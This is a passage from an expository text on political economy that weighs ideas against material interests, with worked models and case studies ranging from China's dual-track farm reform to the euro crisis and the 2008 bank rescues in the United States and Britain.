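China's farm reform, which began in the late 1970s, is Rodrik's clearest example. Under central planning, farmers had to deliver grain to the state at a low fixed price. Freeing prices would have raised output, but it would also have cost the state revenue and city workers their cheap food. If the only options are the plan and the market, a model based on interests predicts no reform, because the losers include the state and groups that the regime favoured. The government found a third option, dual-track reform, which kept the quota at the plan price and let farmers sell anything above it at market prices.

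In a hypothetical example, a village grows 100 units of grain and must sell them all to the state at 1 yuan each, and the state resells them to city workers at the same price. The village could grow 40 more units for 2 yuan each, and other buyers would pay 3 yuan each. Under the plan it doesn't grow them, because extra grain would also sell for only 1 yuan.

If the government abolishes the plan, the village sells 140 units at 3 yuan each. It earns 2 yuan more on each of the first 100 units and makes 1 yuan on each of the other 40, for a total gain of 240 yuan. The city workers pay 2 yuan more for each of their 100 units, so they lose 200 yuan. Under the dual track, the village still hands over 100 units at 1 yuan each, then sells 40 at 3 yuan each and gains 40 yuan, while the workers lose nothing.

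| Change compared with the plan (yuan) | Plan abolished | Dual track |
|---|---|---|
| Village | +240 | +40 |
| City workers | −200 | 0 |
| Total | +40 | +40 |

The total gain is the same because a farmer deciding whether to grow one more unit considers the price of that unit, which is 3 yuan in both cases. The quota is a fixed charge that the village pays however much it grows. The state has to enforce the quota, since the village would earn 2 yuan more on every quota unit it sold on the market instead. The state also has to avoid raising the quota in response to the larger harvest, or farmers will stop growing the extra grain.

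Nobody in this example changes their aims or gains power. The outcome changes because someone thought of another policy, which makes the idea an independent cause in the sense set out earlier. The idea also does more than a focal point, since it adds a new possible agreement. But the powerful still had a veto, and they did not use it because the new policy left them no worse off.

Rodrik notes that the Communist leadership refused to consider such policies until Mao's death, and he attributes the change to new ideas among those in power. But Mao's death also changed who held power, even though the party stayed in charge, so a materialist can cite the case too. The idea also didn't depend on a story about what had gone wrong. Farmers were already selling grain on black markets, and officials saw that this made the farmers richer without harming the state. The case is good evidence that policy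 ideas matter, but weaker evidence that crisis narratives do.

Sometimes the losers would accept compensation but don't trust the winners to pay it. White South Africans faced this problem before the transition of 1994. Sanctions were hurting the economy, and whites would have been better off under democracy if they could have counted on moderate taxes. The new constitutional arrangements left important public services to the provinces and drew borders that kept at least one province, the Western Cape, under the minority's control. Robert Inman and Daniel Rubinfeld argue that this restrained the national government, because the province could respond to heavy taxes by cutting services to its black residents. As in China, a new institutional design made possible a deal that existing interests had seemed to rule out.

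### Selling a worldview and selling an identity

Clever design does not help a politician whose policy would hurt most voters. In *The Political Economy of Ideas*, Mukand and Rodrik (2018) model such a politician as a rich challenger who wants a policy such as lower taxes when most voters are poor. If people judge policies only by the effect on their incomes, the challenger needs luck or charm to win. The alternative is to find a "meme", their word for a slogan, story or image that carries an idea to voters. A worldview meme changes what voters think a policy will do. An identity meme changes which group they feel they belong to, so that someone who used to vote as a worker votes as a member of a religion or race instead.

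Suppose a poor voter takes home 100 under present taxes. A tax cut would raise this to 120 if it makes the economy grow, and lower it to 80 if it doesn't, because public spending would fall. A voter who thinks the cut has a 40 per cent chance of producing growth expects 96 from it, and so votes against it.

Ash, Mukand and Rodrik (2024), in *Economic Interests, Worldviews, and Identities*, develop this model and treat a meme as something that stops unwelcome evidence from reaching voters. Suppose that four voters in five would normally notice a warning sign if the tax cut was going to fail, and that the meme blocks half of these warnings. A voter who notices nothing cannot tell whether there was a warning sign. For this voter, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the tax cut a 53 per cent chance of working, so the voter expects about 101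 and supports it. Blocking warnings makes silence less reassuring to each voter, but it also raises the share of voters who hear nothing when the cut is going to fail from one in five to three in five. The meme therefore works even on voters who reason correctly.

An identity meme can win the same vote without changing the voter's beliefs about taxes. If the voter comes to feel part of the challenger's group, and sharing an identity with the winner is worth 5, the tax cut is worth 101 even at the original odds.

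A more sceptical voter, who gives the tax cut only a 30 per cent chance, expects 92 from it. The worldview meme or the identity meme alone raises this to about 97, which is not enough, but together they raise it to about 102. Mukand and Rodrik also describe an effect they call association. If people enjoy belonging to a group more when it is doing well, persuading them that a policy will enrich the group also makes the identity more attractive. But money spent on one kind of meme is not available for the other, so the two reinforce each other only if these effects are strong enough to outweigh this.

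Mukand and Rodrik's model also predicts that the rich will invest more in memes after a shock that increases inequality, because the poor majority then wants more redistribution and the rich have more to lose from it. The party of the poor responds with messages that keep attention on class. Mukand and Rodrik add that recessions and unemployment make people more receptive to new ideas. Hay and Blyth would agree, but in this model the motive for supplying those ideas is material.

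### Evidence from campaign advertisements

Ash and colleagues tested these predictions using data on about 60,000 television advertisements from American election campaigns between 2000 and 2018. Coders at the Wesleyan Media Project had labelled each advertisement by issue. The shock they studied was competition from Chinese imports, which closed factories in some areas and hardly affected others, depending on what local firms made.

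Areas that imported more from China might have differed in other ways that affected their politics, so the researchers predicted each area's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and the growth of China's exports to countries other than the United States. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure, roughly a typical difference between areas, raised local unemployment by 1.2 percentage points.

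Between 2008 and 2018, Republicans devoted a larger share of their advertisements to abortion, guns and moral values in the more exposed areas. On average, 1.9 per cent of Republican advertisements featured abortion, and an increase of one standard deviation in exposure added about 0.3 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the average. The proportional increases were 10 per cent for guns and 8 per cent for moral values. These changes are modest, but voters' economic interests don't obviously explain why a factory closure should lead to advertisements about abortion. Both parties also talked more about jobs, as an explanation based on interests would predict.

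Ash and colleagues used Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem to check whether Republican politicians were simply following their voters. Republican respondents in areas exposed to Chinese competition did not become more likely to name abortion or guns, which suggests that the politicians moved first. The test is blunt, because someone can come to care much more about guns and still name the economy. Other research has found that Chinese competition increased the Republican vote and the audience of Fox News, so voter demand may have played some part.

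The other findings are weaker. Democrats seemed to advertise more about taxes and welfare, but these results change a good deal when the researchers control for other local characteristics. Republicans produced more advertisements that combined economic themes such as taxes with moral ones such as abortion, as the model predicts, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive. The data cover only what politicians offered, so they cannot show whether the advertisements changed votes or laws.

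### When ideas turn on their sponsors

People who use a narrative may find it hard to drop once it stops being useful, which would not be so if narratives were merely excuses. Mukand and Rodrik show why by extending their model to two elections. In the first, a rich challenger persuades voters to accept a policy that does not suit the state of the economy. A recession follows, the policy makes it worse, and identity memes become easier to find. A poorer rival then uses one to win the second election with a populist policy that hurts the rich and possibly everyone else.

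Mukand and Rodrik use Brexit as an example. Financial interests in London helped spread the idea that governments must balance their budgets, and even Labour politicians found it hard to argue against. The government cut spending, and research by Becker and colleagues suggests that the households that suffered most may have tipped the referendum towards leaving the European Union. Mukand and Rodrik expected Brexit to be the worst blow to London's financial interests in more than half a century.

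This argument has many steps, and each is open to doubt. A rationalist could also say that the financiers were pursuing their interests and made a mistake. But they could make this mistake only if the idea kept affecting politics after it stopped serving its sponsors. If the rationalization objection were right, an idea could not have that effect.

### Policy, coalition and narrative as a package

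Memes help a politician win over voters one at a time. Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler (2022), in *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, study competition between platforms, each of which combines a policy, a coalition of social groups and a narrative. Their narratives are simpler than Hay's, since each is only a claim about what causes a good or bad result. Roos and Reccius (2022), in *Narratives in economics*, give an example from earlier work by Eliaz and Spiegler, in which trade policy affects imports from China, which in turn affect employment. Roos and Reccius's own definition requires more of a narrative. Among other things, it must make sense of events for a social group and suggest what to do.

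One policy Eliaz and colleagues have in mind is a carbon tax. Assume for simplicity that the environment does well whenever the tax is in force and badly whenever it isn't. The true narrative is that the tax causes the result. A "denialist" narrative is that outside forces cause it, and a "tribal" one is that it depends on who is in power.

People check these narratives against the record, but which part of the record they check depends on the narrative. Those who hear that the tax matters look at how often results were good in years with the tax. Those who hear that outside forces matter take the average over all years, and those who hear that it matters who governs look at the years when a particular group was in power. All of these figures are accurate, but the last two lead people to mistake a correlation for a cause.

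A group's support for a platform is this frequency of good results multiplied by how much the group likes the policy for its own reasons, such as what the tax would cost its members. A platform's strength is the total support of everyone in the coalition, and the strongest platform wins.

Suppose group 1's own liking is 1 for the tax and 2 for having no tax, while group 2's is low for the tax and 3 for having no tax. If the tax has always been in force, the record is perfect, and group 1's platform of keeping the tax has a strength of 1. Group 2 can say that the environment depends on outside forces, point to the same perfect record, and offer to abolish the tax. That platform has a strength of 3, so it wins.

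Each year without the tax makes the record worse. When good years fall below two thirds of the total, group 2's platform drops below 2. Group 1 can then beat it by also abolishing the tax and reminding people how well things went when group 1 was in power. This worsens group 1's record, and the true narrative becomes competitive again. In the long run each of the three platforms wins a third of the time, so the tax is in force only one year in three.

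The false narratives survive by attributing the tax's good results to something else. They never take over completely, because without the tax there would be no good years to misattribute. Interests still matter a great deal, since the tax would always win if group 1 liked it at least as much as group 2 liked having none.

With more than two groups, choosing a narrative also means choosing allies. A coalition that says things go well when a particular group is out of power must exclude that group, even if it supports the same policy. The coalition loses the group's support but gains a more convincing story. In one example, the centre joins one faction of the right and credits good results to keeping the other faction out, although both factions want the same policy. At other times, the centre joins the second faction and excludes the first.

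More factions generally mean more groups to blame. When society divides into camps and each camp into factions, the useful policy prevails for a share of the time equal to

H / (C + R × E).

H is everyone's combined liking for the useful policy, and C and E are the centre's and the right's liking for the harmful one. R measures how finely the camps have split, and equals 1 when each camp has two factions and 3 when each has four. If H is 2 and C and E are both 3, going from two factions per camp to four cuts the useful policy's share from a third to a sixth. But the share returns to a third if people are willing to blame any combination of factions within a camp, because blaming a small group then fits the record less well.

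In Blyth's account, the diagnosis comes first and makes the coalition possible. In this model, the two depend on each other, because the coalition's membership affects which narratives will convince people. Anyone who divides effort between narratives and coalitions therefore cannot treat them as separate choices. The model is better suited to recurring problems such as inflation than to an unfamiliar crisis, when people have little record to check and face the uncertainty that Blyth describes.

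### Who pays for the ideas?

Models like these can establish that ideas may affect outcomes. Rodrik's argument shows that the same interests and distribution of power may lead to different outcomes, depending on what people believe and which policies they have thought of. This is enough to answer both critics who say that interests must always decide the outcome and constructivists who think that rational-choice models have no place for ideas. But the models cannot show how often ideas change the outcome. With a weaker identity or a stronger liking for the carbon tax, the same equations imply that the memes and false narratives change nothing.

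The objection that sponsors choose the ideas applies to memes too. Ash and colleagues practically build sponsorship into their model, since the challenger invests in memes to win office and serve the interests of the rich. Eliaz and colleagues assume instead that political entrepreneurs can freely enter the competition with any platform. If it takes a large television budget to be heard, the winning platform is only the strongest of those that had a sponsor.

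Mukand and Rodrik anticipate this criticism and ask, as Blyth does, where powerful people get their ideas about their own interests. They add the case of the American tax cuts of 1981. According to Monica Prasad's history, business groups opposed the cuts in personal income tax at the centre of the law because they feared large deficits and inflation. The economist Arthur Laffer had argued that lower rates would encourage so much work and investment that revenue need not fall. His argument gave Ronald Reagan a tax cut that he could persuade ordinary voters to support. Many business leaders became enthusiastic about such cuts only later, so business does not seem to have paid for the idea in advance. Still, Reagan already wanted to cut taxes, so Laffer may have given him a better argument without changing his aims.

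Mukand and Rodrik also return to Stigler's example, the repeal of Britain's tariffs on grain. In 1844 Conservative members of Parliament voted 308 to 1 against repeal, and two years later 114 of them had changed sides. Mukand and Rodrik think the slow decline of agriculture cannot explain such a sudden reversal, and they give more weight to Peel's success in presenting repeal as a national interest. But gradual economic pressure can cause a sudden political change, and the Irish potato crop had failed in the meantime.

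Mukand and Rodrik suggest that future research separate ideas from interests by looking at what people wanted and believed beforehand. Behaviour that an analyst could have predicted from those wants and beliefs counts as the effect of interests, and behaviour that follows from a later change in identity or worldview counts as the effect of ideas. Researchers can apply this rule if they record people's beliefs before a campaign begins. But under this rule an idea becomes an interest once people have held it long enough, and Mukand and Rodrik conclude that interests decide everything in the very short run and ideas in the long run. Blyth, by contrast, would expect ideas to matter most in the middle of a crisis.

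## Comparing countries that faced the same crisis

Researchers can study how often ideas change policy by comparing countries that went through the same crisis. If a slump does similar damage in two countries, and the same groups stand to gain or lose from each remedy, an explanation based on interests predicts the same policy in both. If the policies differ, something else caused the difference, possibly what people believed about the slump. If governments with opposite beliefs adopt the same policy, the beliefs probably made little difference.

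John Stuart Mill, who set out this method in the 1840s, doubted that anyone could apply it to whole nations, because no two are alike in every respect but one. There are also too few nations to compare. Suppose four things might affect whether a government borrows to fight a slump: whether economists recommend it, whether unions are strong, whether farmers will support it, and whether the currency is free to fall. Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 possible combinations, and a study of five countries can observe at most five. Governments also copy one another, so five countries may amount to fewer than five separate tests. And a critic can nearly always find some difference in interests that the researcher overlooked.

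### Three labour parties in one slump

A comparison that extends beyond Sweden and the United States best supports Blyth's claim that a diagnosis has to come before a coalition. In the early 1930s the labour parties of Britain, Germany and Sweden had much the same supporters, industrial workers who were losing their jobs. Britain's Labour government broke up in August 1931 over a cut in unemployment benefit that its chancellor, Philip Snowden, thought necessary to balance the budget. In Germany, trade-union economists drew up a large programme of public works, but the Social Democrats' leading economic thinker, Rudolf Hilferding, opposed it. Only the Swedish party borrowed for public works and continued to do so. Its finance minister, Ernst Wigforss, had long argued that workers had too little to spend. Sheri Berman compared the Swedish and German parties in *The Social Democratic Moment*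 (1998) and traced much of the difference to beliefs that each had held for decades.

The gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange their currency for a fixed amount of gold, complicates the comparison. Sweden left it in September 1931 under a Liberal prime minister, a year before the Social Democrats took office. Snowden and Hilferding made their decisions while the pound and the mark were still on gold, when extra borrowing could start a run on the currency. They may have held the wrong theory, but borrowing was also riskier for them than for the Swedish Social Democrats.

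Ton Notermans's *Money, Markets, and the State* (2000) bases its whole explanation of social democratic economic policy in five European countries on monetary conditions of this kind. In Notermans's view, falling prices discredited tight money in the 1930s whoever was in government, and rising prices discredited loose money in the 1970s. Social democrats could pursue full employment only while they could hold down inflation without tight money, mainly by getting unions to restrain wage claims.

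Britain offers a rough check on the monetary explanation, because it left gold in the same month as Sweden. Two years later, Sweden was borrowing for public works, while Britain's mostly Conservative government was still trying to balance its budget. Leaving gold made a stimulus easier but did not guarantee one. However, a Conservative government and a Social Democratic one answer to different voters, so interests could still explain the difference in policy.

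Peter Gourevitch explains the Swedish policy by such interests. *Politics in Hard Times* (1986) follows five countries through three international crises and asks which producers joined forces in each. Gourevitch thinks that any crisis has many possible solutions, and that a government adopts one when enough powerful groups support it. In the Swedish deal of 1933, the farmers' party voted for public works, and the Social Democrats voted for farm price supports that raised food prices for their own supporters. Neither side had to accept the other's economic theory. But falling prices were also ruining German farmers, many of whom turned to the Nazis. The farmers' losses explain why they wanted new allies but not which ones they chose, and Gourevitch accepts that parties, institutions and ideology affected that choice.

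The dispute is just as hard to settle for the 1970s. Oil prices pushed up inflation in most rich countries, but Britain turned decisively to tight money in 1979, while Sweden devalued its currency by 16 per cent in 1982 and kept unemployment low until the end of the 1980s. Notermans can attribute Sweden's delay in tightening to wage restraint, and Blyth to the years business needed to win over economists and politicians. Both explanations fit the timing, because wage restraint was failing at about the time the politicians were persuaded.

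### What Swedish employers wanted

Peter Swenson's *Capitalists against Markets* (2002) challenges Blyth on the same two countries, arguing that employers' interests shaped the welfare state in both, and that labour and reformers succeeded where some employers stood to gain. In the United States, large firms that already paid good wages and pensions were losing business to cheaper rivals during the Depression. A national payroll tax would raise those rivals' costs, so reformers could expect the better-paying firms to accept the Social Security Act once it was law. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson object that employers who accept a law after failing to stop it have not shown that they wanted it.

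In Sweden, the argument is about wages. Exporting firms had to match foreign prices, and they resented the high pay that building workers could win at home. Bargaining between one employers' federation and one union confederation would restrain building workers' pay. After 1945, when workers were scarce, state pensions and sickness insurance would also stop firms from outbidding one another with their own benefits. The table sets out the main facts in this dispute.

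| Fact | Cited in support of | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|
| From the early 1900s the employers' federation used lockouts to push unions towards central bargaining. | Employers' interests | Yes. Employers wanted this long before the slump. |
| Employers and unions signed a lasting agreement at Saltsjöbaden in 1938. | Both | No. Shared beliefs or a convenient bargain could have produced it. |
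| After 1945 the federation tried to stop its members from competing for workers with pay and benefits. | Employers' interests | Partly. It supplies a motive for wanting state benefits. |
| The federation opposed a compulsory earnings-related pension in the late 1950s. | Labour's power | Yes. Employers did not want the whole welfare state. |
| The Social Democrats followed orthodox policy in the 1920s and a stimulus from 1933, with similar voters. | Ideas | Partly. The slump of the early 1920s was at least as deep, but Sweden was then returning to gold, which it had left by 1933. |

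The lockouts are good evidence for Swenson, because beliefs that spread in the 1930s cannot have created a demand that employers were already making thirty years earlier. The pension dispute counts against him. The federation backed a voluntary scheme in the referendum of 1957, and the compulsory one passed by a single vote in 1959. He can answer that employers objected less to the pension than to the huge public funds that came with it. Even if that is wrong, the episode shows the power of organised labour, which does not support Blyth's argument either.

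None of these facts about employers explains why the government fought the slump with borrowed money. The relevant evidence on that question is that the Social Democrats changed their policy and two similar parties did not. Hay reviewed the books by Blyth, Notermans and Swenson together in 2004, in a review whose title begins *Ideas, Interests and Institutions*. The books compete less than one might expect, since Swenson is strongest on who bargained with whom, Notermans on when governments could afford to spend, and Blyth on what governments thought spending would do.

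### From stimulus to austerity in eighteen months

Comparing a government with itself a year or two earlier avoids some of these problems, because its laws, parties and industries will hardly have changed. The 2008 financial crisis allows this comparison. Before the crisis, most economists thought that governments should leave ordinary recessions to central banks. By early 2009 the large economies were borrowing to spend, and in June 2010 a summit of the G20 group of the largest economies effectively ended the joint effort.

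*Consensus, Dissensus, and Economic Ideas*, by the political scientist Farrell and the economist Quiggin, uses this swing to test rival explanations. In the bargaining explanation, governments with fixed aims negotiate, and those with the largest markets get most of what they want. Policy should then change when relative market sizes change, but those sizes changed very little in eighteen months.

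Germany is the most informative case because its government adopted a stimulus after saying it would not. In December 2008 the finance minister, Peer Steinbrück, dismissed the British stimulus as "crass Keynesianism", and Chancellor Angela Merkel told her party to trust household common sense over experts. In January 2009 the government announced a stimulus of €50 billion.

Meanwhile, the German Council of Economic Experts, five prominent professors who advise the government without belonging to it, had changed its position. It had rejected Keynesian policy since the early 1970s, but in late 2008 it called the government's first package inadequate. The leader of the Social Democrats in parliament suggested abolishing the council. Merkel then met a group of economists and business leaders, who persuaded her that her resistance to a stimulus was becoming a political liability. An election was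 due in 2009, but both large parties were in the government and had opposed a stimulus, so neither could easily exploit the issue. Farrell and Quiggin found no sign that other countries had threatened Germany or offered it anything.

Politicians rarely attack advisers whose opinions do them no harm, so the council probably did make a difference. But Germany's circumstances were changing too. Its exporters' orders were collapsing that winter, and output fell by more than 5 per cent in 2009. Large firms and unions were already asking for a bigger stimulus, and some of the people who changed Merkel's mind ran businesses. Farrell and Quiggin answer that these groups would have struggled to state their demands and unite behind them without the economists' support. They are applying Blyth's argument about coalitions, but offer little direct evidence for it in the German case.

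Their evidence from the European Central Bank is better, because it includes what officials thought in private. The officials disliked the stimulus but did not say so in public while economists seemed to agree on it. One recalled that the bank had never really abandoned the older view. The apparent consensus made it harder for them to disagree openly, but it did not change their minds.

In 2010 economists began to disagree publicly. Greece had revealed that its deficit was far larger than it had reported, and investors became alarmed. That April, European finance ministers invited the Harvard economist Alberto Alesina to present his argument that spending cuts can help growth by restoring confidence, and their official statement cited his paper. The German finance ministry pointed out that experts were now divided and sided with those who shared its view.

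Farrell and Quiggin call public spending a "hinge" issue, one that connects a contest among economists to a contest among politicians. Economists gain prestige in their profession when governments listen to them, and politicians gain authority when well-known economists agree with them. A minister who dislikes the prevailing advice only needs to show that economists disagree about it. The minister therefore has a reason to promote a dissenter, and the dissenter has a reason to accept.

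If this is right, the effect of ideas depends on how united the experts appear. Politicians suffer politically for disagreeing with economists who seem to agree with each other, but when economists are openly divided, politicians can pick the ones who support what they already wanted. According to the rationalization objection, politicians always do this.

The test is less clean for 2010 than for 2008, because power, interests and expert opinion all moved in the same direction within a few months. Farrell and Quiggin see no shift in the usual measures of bargaining power, but they observe that the Greek crisis moved decisions to European bodies, where Germany had more influence. The Obama administration could no longer get another stimulus through Congress. Germany's economy was growing again, by about 4 per cent that year, so its firms needed less help.

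Later events separate the two explanations somewhat better. Wolfgang Schäuble, Steinbrück's successor, had cited a paper in which Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff found that growth suffers when public debt is high. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other problems in it. They put average growth in the most indebted countries at 2.2 per cent, whereas the paper had put it slightly below zero. This is close to the ideal test, in which an idea is discredited for reasons unrelated to interests. The European Commission gave several governments more time to cut their deficits that year, but it had started doing so before the error came to light. Germany went on to balance its budget. By 2016 Keynesian economics had recovered much of its standing, yet when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United States again called for more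 spending that year, Germany again refused. Farrell and Quiggin point out that Keynesianism still had prominent critics. It seems at least as likely that Germany refused because it no longer had much use for a stimulus.

### Who paid for the euro crisis

Interests explain the next stage of the crisis better. In the decade after the euro's launch, banks in northern Europe lent heavily to the south and to Ireland. According to Frieden and Walter (2017), in *Understanding the Political Economy of the Eurozone Crisis*, inflation between 1998 and 2007 averaged 1.5 per cent a year in Germany and 3.2 per cent in Spain. Over ten years, that difference raises Spanish prices by about 18 per cent relative to German ones. Labour costs per unit of output fell by 3.9 per cent in Germany and rose by 30.4 per cent in Spain. Countries such as Spain imported more than they exported and borrowed the difference.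 When the lending stopped, they could neither repay their debts nor keep importing more than they exported.

A country in this position has three options. It can devalue its currency, which makes its exports cheaper, but a euro member would have to leave the euro first. It can cut spending and wages at home until its prices fall. Or others can cover the gap by lending more or forgiving old debts. Countries with trade surpluses could share the burden by spending more and letting their own prices rise.

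Walter, Ray and Redeker (2023), in *The Politics of Bad Options*, show how little of this sharing took place.

| | Deficit countries | Surplus countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Tax rates, 2010–14** | All raised them | Little or no change, except increases in Austria |
| **External balance, 2008–13** | Deficits shrank, and most became surpluses | Surpluses held steady or grew |
| **Output and jobs, 2007–13** | Output fell and unemployment rose steeply | Much smaller losses; in Germany output grew and unemployment fell |

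In three of the five main debtor countries, output fell back to its level in 1999, the year the euro began. Youth unemployment in Greece and Spain exceeded 50 per cent for part of the crisis. Taxpayers lent Greece €215.9 billion in its first two bailouts, but only about 5 per cent of that, or €11 billion, reached the Greek state budget. Most of the rest went towards old debts and interest, and many of the banks that received it were in surplus countries.

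Walter and colleagues explain this by looking at every option, including those that governments rejected. People compare how much a devaluation would hurt them with how much cuts at home would, and prefer whichever hurts less. Those who would lose badly from both want outside money. Greece's acceptance of such severe austerity looks less strange if the alternative was to default or leave the euro. Walter and colleagues surveyed about 700 interest groups across Europe, and most of those in the debtor countries thought that alternative was worse than austerity. Surplus governments could avoid unpopular changes at home by lending on strict conditions. They also cite a separate study of 47 disputed reforms between 2010 and 2015, which found the same division between creditor states, which generally wanted budget discipline, and debtor states, which wanted transfers.

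Blyth's argument about uncertainty still partly applies here. No country had ever left the euro, so nobody knew what leaving would cost, and groups that feared it were relying on a theory of what would happen. But people who disagreed about the exact cost could still agree that it would be enormous. In that case, a rough idea of one's interests may be enough to act on.

The treatment of Greek debt is a better test, because creditor governments changed their policy without changing their account of the crisis. They blamed Greek overspending in both 2010 and 2012, but they insisted on full repayment in 2010 and accepted large losses for private lenders in March 2012. Between those dates, banks in the creditor countries had sharply reduced their exposure to Greece. An explanation based on creditors' interests predicts this change in policy. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the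 debt was also so large that Greece could probably never have repaid it in full.

Interests explain less well why the settlement was so one-sided. Creditors have more power than debtors in most debt crises, but debtors can threaten to stop paying, and nearly all such crises end with some debt relief. Spain, Portugal and Ireland got no significant relief. Frieden and Walter offer five reasons. Creditors could cut debtors off from credit, and they could hint at expelling them from the euro. Debtor countries depended so heavily on trade and finance within Europe that they could not risk their reputations. Creditors also pressed the IMF to ignore its own rules, which would have required substantial relief. The last reason is that creditor countries successfully presented the crisis as the debtors' fault. The other four concern power and dependence, but Frieden and Walter, who explain the crisis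 by conflicts over money, evidently did not think those four were enough.

### Saints and sinners

For constructivists, this last reason is the main one. Matthijs and McNamara (2015), in *The Euro Crisis' Theory Effect*, ask why austerity won when other accounts of the crisis were available in the spring of 2010. In one account, the euro was badly designed, with a shared currency but no shared budget, and the remedies included pooling government debt. The account that won was about thrifty northerners and spendthrift southerners. In that account, the trouble came from national failings, so each offender had to reform at home, and joint bonds looked like a reward for bad behaviour. "Theory effect" is the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for a theory that helps to bring about the world it describes.

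The story fitted Greece well enough. It did not fit Spain or Ireland, whose governments had balanced their budgets before the crisis and went into debt largely by rescuing banks. All three countries still got austerity. To constructivists such as Matthijs and McNamara, this suggests that policy followed the story rather than the facts. A materialist would say that creditors want repayment whatever caused the debt, and that they used whichever story supported it. German economists promoted this one alongside business and financial interests, which again raises the question of who sponsors ideas. Because creditor governments both believed the story and gained from it, their case cannot show whether ideas or interests decided the outcome.

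*Asymmetric Governance and the Transformation of Employment Relations in the Eurozone* uses ideas to explain the same uneven outcome that Walter and colleagues describe, with austerity and weaker labour protections in the countries that needed bailouts and protection for the creditors' banks. It argues that ideas matter when policymakers frame them in a way that builds support. However, the public in creditor countries gave little support. According to Walter and colleagues, 61 per cent of Germans surveyed in January 2012 opposed bailout payments to indebted members, and the bailouts went ahead anyway. Governments had described them as solidarity with the south and said much less about the benefit to their own banks, probably because rescuing banks was even less popular. The appeal to solidarity looks like a rationalization that was not very successful.

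A third explanation puts institutions ahead of both stories and pressure groups. Iversen and Soskice (2017) argue that northern and southern Europe have different kinds of capitalism, whose institutions require different economic policies, and that a single currency could not suit both. They describe the attempts to solve the crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side suffers from delay but holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. This accounts for years of half-measures even if everybody understood the problem, so a long deadlock is poor evidence that Europeans were misled by a bad idea.

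### Who pays, by what means and when

In 2009, someone who knew only which countries owed money to which others could have predicted fairly well who would bear most of the cost. Predicting which instruments governments would use, or in which year, would have been much harder.

Germany rejected joint bonds because they would make its taxpayers share the risk of southern debt. Yet it tolerated the European Central Bank's purchases of southern bonds, which also spread that risk because the bank belongs to all the members. In July 2012 the bank's president, Mario Draghi, said it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and a new bond-buying programme followed. Walter and colleagues borrow Waltraud Schelkle's phrase "solidarity by stealth" for such help. Although the two policies had partly similar effects on who carried the risk, bond-buying was much more acceptable politically, apparently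 because it looked like monetary policy while joint bonds looked like a transfer between nations.

The timing is no easier to explain. Creditor countries had wanted to keep the euro together since 2010, but Frieden and Walter point out that the European Central Bank turned to expansionary policy much later than its American and British counterparts. By 2012 the bank had a new president, which favours an explanation from beliefs. The crisis had also reached Italy and Spain, which were too large to bail out in the way Greece had been, and this favours an explanation from interests.

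In July 2020, European Union governments agreed to borrow €750 billion together to recover from the pandemic and to hand out more than half of it as grants. The countries likely to pay the most were largely those that had refused joint bonds ten years earlier, and Germany was now among the plan's sponsors. Nobody could claim that Italians had brought the virus on themselves by overspending, so the story about saints and sinners was hard to apply. One would expect roughly this outcome from Matthijs and McNamara's argument. But the pandemic had also damaged every member's economy at once, German industry needed its suppliers and customers in Italy, and governments presented the borrowing as a one-off. The comparison therefore has the weakness that Mill expected, because the story was not the only thing that differed between the two crises.

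## Bank rescues and bank capital rules after 2008

Comparing countries shows what each government did, but often not who asked for what or who gave way, which process tracing can sometimes show. Bank policy after 2008 suits process tracing because ministers and officials wrote memoirs and gave interviews soon after the decisions. It is also a favorable case for the materialist argument, because governments depend on banks more than on almost any other industry. If structural power decides policy anywhere, it should do so here.

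### Lindblom's argument

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Governments need growth and jobs to stay in office, but in a capitalist economy private firms decide how much to invest and whom to hire. If a new tax or rule makes investment less profitable, firms invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Lindblom called this an "automatic punishing recoil". Firms do not have to plan it, since each is only protecting its own profits. Politicians expect the recoil and usually drop the policy before it happens.

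This explains fairly well why governments of left and right rescued their banks in 2008. If the banks had collapsed, other firms would have lost their credit, and ministers could see that without being lobbied. But banks were vital in all of these countries, so their importance cannot explain why the terms of the rescues differed so much. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson concluded that the fear of losing investment rules out some policies but does not determine which of the others governments choose. They thought instrumental power had to explain the specific decisions.

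### The outside option

The political scientists Culpepper and Reinke (2014) argue in *Structural power and bank bailouts* that Hacker and Pierson gave up on structural power too early. They think earlier writers confused the source of a firm's power with the way that power works, and that both structural and instrumental power can either work automatically or need someone to use them.

| | Someone uses it deliberately | It works automatically |
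|---|---|---|
| **Structural power** | A bank refuses an offer because it can manage without it | Officials drop a rule because they expect banks to lend less |
| **Instrumental power** | Lobbying and campaign donations | Ministers who used to be bankers, and officials who hope to become bankers |

Lindblom's recoil belongs in the top right. Culpepper and Reinke are mainly interested in the top left, where a bank's strength depends on its outside option, which is what it would get if it turned the government down. A bank that earns most of its money abroad has a good outside option, because its home regulator can damage only a small part of its profits. Suppose an angry regulator could cut a bank's home profits by a fifth. A bank that earned everything at home would lose a fifth of its total profits, while one that earned 20 per cent at home would lose only 4 per cent. The second bank can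 turn the government down and accept the loss, without having to threaten to move abroad.

### Two rescues in October 2008

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, the American and British governments offered their banks emergency loans, debt guarantees, and capital in return for shares. Banks welcomed the loans and guarantees but disliked the capital, because new shares reduce the value of existing ones, a government shareholder may interfere, and taking the money suggests that a bank is in trouble. If the scheme is voluntary, healthy banks stay out and the state ends up owning parts of the worst ones. Both governments therefore wanted all the large banks to take part.

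The American Treasury secretary, Hank Paulson, summoned the heads of the nine largest banks to a meeting on 13 October. He had prepared to warn them that regulators would make them take government capital if they did not want it. According to Culpepper and Reinke, the head of Wells Fargo asked why he was there to discuss a bailout of the others. Paulson pointed to the regulators and said they would call him the next day to tell him that his bank was short of capital and could not raise any privately. All nine banks took the capital, which totalled $125 billion.

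British ministers could not do this to HSBC. "We couldn't force HSBC," a senior adviser told Culpepper and Reinke, adding that the bank had threatened to go to court. John Gieve, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recalled that HSBC sent the head of its British business to meetings with the chancellor, rather than its chairman or chief executive. The government put $111 billion into two weak banks, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and the newly merged Lloyds and HBOS, and none into HSBC.

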